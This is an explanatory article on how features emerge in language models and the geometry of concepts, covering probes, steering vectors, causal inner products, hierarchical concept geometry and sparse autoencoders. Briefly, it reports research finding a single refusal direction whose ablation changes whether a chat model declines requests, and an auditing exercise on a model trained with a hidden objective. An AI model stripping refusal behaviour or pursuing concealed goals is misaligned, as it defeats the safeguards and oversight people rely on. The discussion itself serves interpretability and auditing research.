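# How features emerge in language models, and the geometry of the concepts they encode

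## What a feature is, and what it means for one to emerge

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Between input and prediction, the model works only with lists of numbers. Many familiar categories, such as plural nouns or the months of the year, correspond to directions or shapes among those numbers. The network starts from random settings and acquires these patterns as it trains. Researchers can save copies of the network during training and look for when each pattern appears.

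### From text to points in a space

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token embedding. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the current vector at a token's position and adds the result to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

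An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. In a very small model, it may hold 512 numbers. Just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, these 512 numbers give the position of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the representation space of that layer. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, but attention adds different information in each case, so the two activations move apart over the layers.

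Researchers look for meaningful directions in the residual stream and mostly ignore its axes, because the individual coordinates need not mean anything. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

### Training and checkpoints

At step 0 the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its matrices, are random. At each training step the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Training uses no labels for concepts such as "plural" or "month". To follow a feature through training, a researcher runs the same sentences through a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different steps, and compares the activations.

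Most of this work uses Pythia, a suite of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and again on a version of it without near-duplicates. All the models trained on the same version were trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest model has 6 layers and activations of 512 numbers, and the largest has 36 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. Training runs for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, about 300 billion tokens in all.

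The model card for *Pythia-70M*, the smallest model in the suite from the research group EleutherAI, lists 154 checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Eleven checkpoints fall within the first 1.1 billion tokens, so fast early changes are visible in some detail. After that, successive checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, and a feature that forms within a few hundred steps will look instantaneous. The Pythia models are also small and old by present standards, so results about them may not hold for other models.

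### Concepts and features

A concept is a property or category that a person can describe, such as "plural", "bird", or "written in French". A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes as an identifiable pattern in its activations. Features often correspond to concepts, but they don't have to.

"Feature" has been hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a model has discovered that people have not. They tentatively chose the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit inside a layer), and acknowledged that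 it is slightly circular.

Researchers can misread a model if they assume that its features match their own concepts, as an experiment with the board game Othello shows. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. The model had been trained only on records of moves. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", the same kind of probe reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model did encode the board, but by whose stone was on each square rather than by black and white, which were the researchers' concepts.

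*My stone* is still a concept that people have, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. The paper shows that such features are possible and leaves open the empirical question of whether trained models contain them.

### A relation between concepts as a relation between points

The best-known early sign that meaning could take geometric form came from word embeddings, simpler systems that give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector from *man* to *woman* was roughly the same as the vector from *king* to *queen*, so the four words form an approximate parallelogram. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* therefore gives a result near *queen*.

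In a two-dimensional example, *man* is at (−2, −1), *woman* at (−2, 1), *king* at (2, −1) and *queen* at (2, 1). The first coordinate represents royalty and the second represents gender. *King* minus *man* is (4, 0), the step from commoner to monarch. Adding this to *woman* gives (2, 1), which is *queen*.

In real embeddings, the parallelogram holds for some relations and fails for many others. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored a reported 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger collection with other kinds of relation. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the collection is named. Theorists trace the pattern to statistics of which words occur together.

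### Four tools of description

The same four points can serve to introduce the measurements on which nearly all of this research relies.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For *king* and *queen* that is 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3. If one vector has length one, the inner product measures how far the other extends in its direction. Along the gender direction (0, 1), *king* scores −1 and *queen* scores 1. A linear probe reads a concept from an activation by taking an inner product and comparing the result with a threshold.

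Two vectors can have a large inner product just because they are long. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors for all four words have length √5, so the cosine of *king* and *queen* is 3/5, and that of *man* and *queen*, which are at opposite corners, is −1.

Cosines are easy to misread. Adding (10, 10) to every word's vector keeps the parallelogram's shape but changes the cosine of *man* and *queen* from −1 to 0.99, because all four words now lie far out in the same direction. Researchers therefore often subtract the average vector first. In high dimensions, chance alone would also produce a near-zero cosine between two concepts. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.04 in size. Lee and colleagues report that this observation weakened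 a prominent claim that models place independent concepts at right angles.

Principal components are the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those before it. The four words have a variance of 4 along the royalty axis and 1 along the gender axis, so the first component is royalty and accounts for 80% of the total. Most pictures of representation spaces are made by keeping the first two or three components and discarding the rest. But variance doesn't measure importance, and Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warns in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that what looks like noise outside the leading components may be essential to the geometry.

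The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between every pair of vectors in a set:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| woman | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| king | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| queen | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

The Gram matrix also determines distances. The squared distance between *man* and *woman* is 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4, and the same calculation for *king* and *queen* gives 4, so those two sides of the parallelogram are equal. If the plane is rotated by 45 degrees, neither coordinate stands for royalty or gender any more, but every entry in the table stays the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use such a rotation to show that neurons can respond to a mixture of features while the features remain perpendicular. Because the Gram matrix does not depend on the choice of axes, it can also be used to compare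 two models, or two checkpoints, whose coordinates do not correspond.

### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from the word analogies. It claims that models encode concepts as directions, so that linear operations can read a concept out or change it. As a formula, the activation *h* for an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum,

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

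where each *w* is the direction of one feature and each ρ(x) is the strength of that feature in the input. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text; only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, has to be linear.

The strong form of this claim, that all features are directions, has counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to falsify, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that a testable version must name one feature, one model, one place in that model and one set of inputs. The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Olah concedes that the 2022 definition conflated two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He now considers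 the second idea the important one, and it allows features to have several dimensions.

In an older proposal, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whose work Pierucci and colleagues cite as a precedent, describes concepts as regions of a space whose dimensions and distances carry meaning. In a space of hue, saturation and brightness, for example, "red" is a region with better and worse examples inside it. Gärdenfors's space comes with meaningful dimensions, whereas researchers have to find them in a language model's residual stream.

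If features are directions, a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular features, and English text surely has more properties worth tracking than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so high-dimensional spaces have room for many extra features.

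Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three directions in a plane, each of length one and 120 degrees from the others. The inner product of any two is −1/2. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the features' strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were active. So the scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Small artificial networks trained on sparse features adopt arrangements of this kind, though Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models* that it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

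### Three senses of "emergent"

In research on training checkpoints, an emergent feature is one that is absent or weak at initialisation and present at a later checkpoint. It can develop gradually, and it can appear even in a tiny model. Elsewhere, "emergent" often describes abilities that larger finished models have and smaller ones lack. The word also describes test scores that stay flat and then jump.

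Emergence during training and emergence with size can overlap. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on a task correlated with the frequency of the relevant terms in the training data only after step 65,000, and largely only in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more. They measured behaviour and did not identify a feature behind it.

A jump in a test score is weak evidence of a jump inside the model, because the score can rise sharply while the model improves steadily. Suppose a test gives credit only when five tokens in a row are right, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. The share of correct answers then rises from 3% to 59%, and most of that increase comes in the second half.

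A feature can be present before any test detects it. If the Othello researchers had tested only for black and white, they would have missed an encoding that was already there. Shi and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand, in which a single number stores two independent on/off features as the first minus the second. If both are rarely on, a decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is almost always right. But the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. So a probe can score poorly at an early checkpoint even when the model already encodes the feature in another form.

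Researchers can also mistake a probe's success for emergence. An untrained network already gives different tokens different random vectors, so a probe can pick out some properties at step 0. Only improvement on that baseline counts as emergence.

### Kinds of evidence

Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, since a property may be readable from the activations even when nothing later in the model depends on it. Probes can provide evidence that a representation has formed, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

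| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Labelled measurements, such as probes | Is a concept that the researcher chose in advance readable from the activations? |
| Unlabelled dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from activations alone | Which features are there that nobody thought to look for? |
| Interventions: removing a feature (ablation) or pushing an activation along it (steering) | Does the model's output depend on the feature? |
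| Whole-space statistics | How do the activations, taken together, fill the space? |
| Training checkpoints | When does a feature appear, and what appears before it? |
| Small controlled models | Does a method recover the right features when the researcher already knows them? |
| Theory | Why would this data and this training objective produce this arrangement? |

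## Locating labelled concepts as directions in a trained model

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model encodes the difference between French and English. They collect sentences in both languages, run each one through the model, and record the activation at one layer and one token position. Each sentence is now a labelled point in representation space, and the researcher looks for a direction that separates the two groups.

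### Probes and class means

A linear probe computes a reading by taking the inner product of an activation with a vector of weights. To train a probe to distinguish French sentences from English ones, for example, researchers fit the weights and a threshold on part of the examples, so that readings for French sentences fall above the threshold and those for English sentences fall below. They then measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining examples. If the label is a quantity, such as a year, they fit the probe so that the reading approximates that number.

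An even simpler method is to average the French activations, average the English ones, and subtract. This is the difference of class means.

The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for language (0 for English, 1 for French) and one for whether the text is about a man (0 or 1). Suppose 80% of the French texts are about men, but 20% of the English ones are. The class means are (1, 0.8) for French and (0, 0.2) for English, so their difference is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the language axis.

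A probe can mostly avoid this problem when the language signal is clean, but the noisier that signal is, the more the probe uses the subject's sex as a clue to the language. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a probe, divides each component of the difference between the class means by that coordinate's variance within a class (assuming the coordinates vary independently there). The second coordinate has a variance of 0.16. If the language coordinate has a variance of only 0.01, the weights are (100, 3.75), which is 2 degrees off the language axis. If its variance is 0.25, the weights are (4, 3.75), which is 43 degrees off.

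### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy also depends on how much the probe can memorise. In 512 dimensions, a linear probe can fit every two-way labelling of 513 points, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Testing on new sentences helps only partly, because the same words turn up again. A probe for nouns and verbs might just have memorised that "table" is usually a noun.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a way to check whether a probe is memorising words. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and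 92% on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points, and the 97% is poor evidence that the model encodes grammar. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points and would be much better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on parts of speech.

When none of the test words appear in the probe's training data, the probe cannot predict their random labels, and control accuracy falls to chance. Holding out whole words, or groups of related words, is therefore another way to rule out memorisation.

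Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's well-known work on space and time used probes to predict quantities. According to Lee and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia models. The probes' performance stopped improving about halfway through the network's layers. Together, the latitude and longitude probes place each name on a map. But a probe that had only learned which country a place is in would also get the coordinates roughly right, so it matters whether the test places come from regions in the probe's training data.

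### Decodable and used

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a concept can be decoded from the activations. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention. Researchers can remove a direction *v* of length one by replacing the activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which sets the component along *v* to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to *h*.

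*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, meaning a chat model declining to answer a request. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of class means for refusal and found that adding this vector and removing its direction were both effective. They reported the two results as evidence for a single refusal direction.

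Interventions can also mislead. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model's output, so researchers need to compare steering results with the effects of random vectors of the same length. If an intervention fails, the model may still use the concept, because it may also store the information elsewhere.

### Concepts as pairs of words

A "direction for a concept" could be the offset between paired words, the weights of a probe, or a vector that steers the model, and it isn't obvious that these should agree. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how they are related at the model's last step, where the probability of the next word *y* is proportional to exp(λ·γ(*y*)). Here λ is the final activation and γ(*y*) is the unembedding vector of *y*.

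One way to define a concept is by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept, such as *king* and *queen*, or *man* and *woman*. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable because all four combinations exist: *king*, *queen*, *roi*, *reine*. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because an output can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

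On the unembedding side, a concept has a direction if the differences between paired words all point the same way. This direction automatically works as a probe. The odds of *queen* against *king* are exp(λ·γ(queen)) divided by exp(λ·γ(king)), so the log odds are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). The inner product of the activation with the gender direction therefore gives the log odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor. Unlike a trained probe, the direction doesn't pick up accidental correlations such as French texts being mostly about men.

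On the activation side, Park and colleagues look for a vector that, when added to λ, raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds for any separable concept. They call this the "embedding" representation, though it refers to the last activation, not the token embeddings at the input. The difference between the activations for "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England," is one example.

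A small example shows why the two versions can differ. Let the unembedding vectors be *king* (0, 0), *roi* (1, 0), *queen* (1, 1) and *reine* (2, 1). The French direction is then (1, 0) and the female direction is (1, 1), 45 degrees away. The table gives each word's score for three activations.

| Activation | king | roi | queen | reine | Log odds of French | Log odds of female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
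| (2, 3), the original | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| (3, 3), after adding (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| (3, 2), after adding (1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Adding the French direction, (1, 0), makes the output more French but also more female. Adding (1, −1) changes only the language. So (1, 0) is the right direction for detecting French, and (1, −1) for steering towards it.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

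The map that sends (x, y) to (x − y, y) leaves *king* and *roi* where they are and moves *queen* to (0, 1) and *reine* to (1, 1). This turns the parallelogram into a square, so the French and female directions, which were 45 degrees apart, are now perpendicular.

The model's predictions stay the same if we also replace every activation (a, b) with (a, a + b). The original activation (2, 3) becomes (2, 5), and the four scores are again 0, 2, 5 and 7. Training rewards only correct probabilities, which are identical in the two versions, so it gives no reason to prefer an angle of 45 degrees to one of 90. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary inner products between unembedding vectors to be meaningful.

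Their remedy is to choose a different inner product, the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular by definition. Finding it directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts. Instead they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it's French tells one almost nothing about whether it's male or female. Given that assumption, one suitable inner product is

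⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a table of how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary.

For the four words above, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Using this inverse, the causal inner product of the French direction (1, 0) and the female direction (1, 1) is 0. Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which is four times the steering direction from the table. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, the causal inner product converts a concept's reading direction into its steering direction. In practice, one can whiten the vectors, which means transforming them so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity, and then use ordinary angles.

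Requiring perpendicularity doesn't completely determine the inner product. In *d* dimensions, it leaves *d* numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to one, conceding that they have no principle for this choice. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they found directions for gender, translation, plurality and the relation of country to capital, among others. Lee and colleagues note that Park and colleagues did not find one for the relation of part to whole.

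The theory is also limited to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the method needs pairs of single tokens, which a concept such as truthfulness doesn't have, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For instance, *king* and *queen* differ in gender but are also different chess pieces.

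### A family of hypotheses

Yao and colleagues generalize from this freedom of coordinates. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that stating one of them requires specifying which transformations count as leaving the representation the same. A collection of transformations is a group if it includes every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. The group action is the rule for how each transformation changes an object.

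The four words remain a parallelogram under any affine map (an invertible linear map, possibly followed by a shift), so *roi* still differs from *king* as *reine* differs from *queen*. The French and female directions may not remain perpendicular, because only similarities (rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling) preserve all angles. A claim about the length of a steering vector requires ruling out rescaling as well. Cosines depend on angles, so reporting one as support for a shared offset assumes more than the offset requires.

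Probes and steering vectors also transform differently. If a matrix *A* is applied to the activations, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe's weights *w* must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w* (the transposed inverse of *A* applied to *w*) to give the same readings. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore has no fixed meaning without a choice of inner product, even though both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length.

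Researchers aren't entirely free to choose the group, because the architecture already allows some transformations that leave the model's function unchanged. Standard dot-product attention compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others by taking inner products. Multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix, and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose, preserves these inner products, so the model computes exactly the same function. The angle between two query vectors can change under this transformation, so it isn't determined by what the model computes.

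The causal inner product gives angles that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because the covariance matrix it uses changes along with the coordinates. Whether those angles are informative is still an open question.

### Hierarchy as perpendicular refinement

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. "King" has the female counterpart "queen", but "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the account to such concepts. They start from a list of words in a category, whiten the unembedding vectors, and estimate a direction along which all the listed words have about the same projection. They then set the length of a vector in that direction to match the projection. This represents "animal" as a vector with a definite length, whereas the earlier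 account represented "male to female" only as a direction.

Category vectors can be added and subtracted because they have lengths as well as directions. Every bird is an animal, so going from "animal" to "bird" shouldn't change the component along the animal vector, which means the difference between the two must be perpendicular to that vector. With made-up numbers, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "bird" might be (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). Each is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. The difference between "bird" and "mammal", (0, 1, −1), is also perpendicular to "animal". The vectors for "bird" and "animal" are not themselves perpendicular, though people often misread the claim that way.

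Sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle for three siblings or a tetrahedron for four. The whole category is the shape those corners span. In the theory, the simplices for a hierarchy with several levels combine into larger polytopes (shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions). Park and colleagues tested the predictions on Google's Gemma model, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that links each word to more general and more specific ones.

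### Random words show the same geometry

The paper's geometry turned out to be less distinctive than it had seemed. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories that should not have produced the same geometry. One set was emotions, where joy and sadness ought to point in opposite directions, and another was five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. Both sets showed the same perpendicularity as the animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. When Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, the animal categories still formed polytopes. These patterns are already there at initialisation, so they don't count as emergent.

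The simplices are easier to explain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, a handful of random vectors will almost never line up this way, so practically any four categories form a tetrahedron.

High dimension also explains part of the near-perpendicularity, because the cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically only about 0.02 in size. Whitening adds to the effect by removing correlations between coordinates, which spreads the word vectors apart as evenly as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular.

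Golechha and colleagues illustrate the consequence with six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose whitened vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Invent a category "blegg" with the members *a*, *b* and *c*, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only *a*. Let the vector for each category be the average of its members, so that "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3. Its inner product with "lant" is 1/3, and its inner product with itself is also 1/3. The step from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", just as the step from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to "animal". (The original example uses the sum of the members instead of the average. With the sum this relation fails, although the relations between siblings still hold.)

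In a comment on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described several that the team had since added.

The first baseline replaced each category's parent with a random one. The step from parent to child was no longer perpendicular to the parent, and the reply presented this as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues are unconvinced, and the algebra supports their doubt. If the child *c* and the random parent *r* are nearly perpendicular, then (c − r)·r is roughly −r·r, which is nonzero unless *r* is zero. So the step would not have been perpendicular to the random parent, whatever the model had learned.

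A second baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that the "animal" list was effectively random. The step stayed perpendicular because, as in the blegg example, the child's words are also on the parent's list. The team then removed this overlap by estimating parent and child from separate sets of words. After this change, the step was still perpendicular with the real vectors but not with the shuffled ones.

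This last test seems to me the strongest part of the reply, though it supports a more modest claim than the original. In the six-token example, a "blegg" vector estimated from *b* and *c* alone gives a reading of zero for *a*, so the relation fails. Real animal words pass because an animal vector estimated from some of them also gives the right reading for others. This is a fact about the trained model, but it's close to what an ordinary probe with held-out words would find.

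The dispute over emotions is still open. In its reply, the team reported a cosine of 0.22 between the vectors for joy and sadness, and argued that the critics' plot had left out the joy vector. The team also argued in correspondence that joy and sadness needn't be opposites, because they are causally separable, as some contexts make both words more likely. The critics still worried about what this means for steering, where one would want to move away from sadness by moving towards joy.

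Concepts may also have a hierarchical geometry that doesn't need exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives one from how often words appear near each other.

### Hierarchies in the inner layers

The results so far reveal little about how a model handles names that take several tokens, such as *Babe Ruth* or *Eastern Asia*, or about what happens before the last layer. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) addressed both in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding. They used five hierarchies (locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms) and four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

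For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", the method uses a linear map to approximate how the model computes its representation of "Japan" from the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in an inner layer. It estimates the map by measuring how small changes in the activation alter the representation and averaging over examples. It learns a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Applying the map in reverse to the representation of "Japan" then gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of the city activations.

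Sakata and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to check which facts the model already knew, and kept only those. They also split the data by whole branches. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, so a map that had only memorised European countries would fail.

They report two scores, which match the distinction between decodable and used. Accuracy is the share of test items whose activation has its largest inner product with the vector for the correct parent. Causality is the share of successful edits. For "Paris is part of", an edit subtracts the vector for France and adds the one for Germany at every layer, and it succeeds if the model then finds "Germany" more probable than "France". The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy first and causality second, were:

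| Method | Locations | Topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' activations | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

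The classifier even had the advantage of training on some of the test data, which it needed because it can't predict labels it has never seen. Class averages did worst throughout. For organisations, the averages identified the right parent about a third of the time and almost never changed the model's answer.

The model's activation for Leping, a city in China, wrongly pointed to India, but at higher levels it correctly pointed to Eastern Asia and Asia. The activation for *dolphin* correctly pointed to cetacean, then wrongly to fish.

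High accuracy didn't guarantee that edits would work. In a comparison restricted to facts that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B reached an accuracy of 0.80 on organisms but a causality of only 0.12. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached an accuracy of 0.90 and a causality of 0.65. It's unclear whether the larger model relies less on these directions or whether the edits suit it less well.

Sakata and colleagues also found that the hierarchical information occupies about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000. Each domain tends to have its own subspace, but the arrangement within them is very similar across domains. Encoding concepts in subspaces like these is a looser form of linearity than a single direction per concept.

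### Concepts as regions

A different approach describes a category by its attributes instead of its members. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives each attribute, such as "has feathers", a direction and a threshold. The points beyond the threshold form a half-space, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap. If "bird" means "can fly, has feathers, lays eggs" and "eagle" adds "can hunt", then the region for "eagle" is a smaller one inside the region for "bird".

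This means concepts can be combined logically. The overlap of two regions is the concept with all the attributes of both, and the smallest concept region containing both is their closest common generalisation. The concepts form a lattice when ordered by inclusion, because every pair has such an overlap and generalisation. The perpendicular account, by contrast, represents "bird" as a particular vector and does not define the overlap of "bird" and "predator".

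Strict boundaries handle exceptions poorly, such as penguins, which are birds but don't fly. Xiong therefore uses gradual boundaries and scores the degree to which one concept falls within another.

The lattice is weak evidence, for much the same reason as the simplices were. Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, even if the table is filled in at random. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether the directions recover the correct attributes. Xiong tested this on five domains from WordNet. Because WordNet doesn't list attributes, GPT-4o chose them and filled in the table, so the test compares the directions with another language model's judgement.

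Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also treat concepts as regions, but derive the regions from the unembedding matrix. Each token has a cell, which contains the final activations for which that token scores highest. "Pet" is the union of the cells for *dog*, *cat* and so on. Because of how the unembedding works, a flat boundary can separate any two cells, even in an untrained model. But a union of cells can have an irregular shape, and a flat boundary may not be able to separate two such unions. Whether "pet" is linearly separable from another category therefore depends on what the model has learned. Ma and Wolfinger show how to check this for any two categories with linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

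## Finding features without labels, and how they are arranged

Probes, class means and word pairs can only find a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small, separate network that researchers fit to activations from one layer of a trained language model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope that if the model stores many features in superposition, with only a few active on each token, the dictionary's directions will match the features' directions.

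Such a dictionary can reveal things nobody thought to look for. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to identify it. One team quickly succeeded by checking which SAE features were active when the model behaved worryingly, then reading training texts that activated the same features.

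### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the network, the encoder, turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

Here *E* is a matrix of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets called biases, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Researchers call each entry of *z* a latent. The SAE learns each latent, which may not match any feature of the language model.

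The second half, the decoder, has one direction *d* for each latent. It rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant vector *c*:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets its strength. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty just by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

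In this example, an activation has two coordinates, *h* = (3, 1), and an SAE has three latents. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, each latent has a bias of −0.5, and there is no constant vector.

| Latent | Direction | Inner product with *h* | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | −3.1 | 0 |

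The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 3 and the loss is 3.5. Without the biases, the reconstruction would be exact, but the penalty would be 4, so the loss would also be 4. The loss is therefore lower for a slightly wrong reconstruction with smaller latents.

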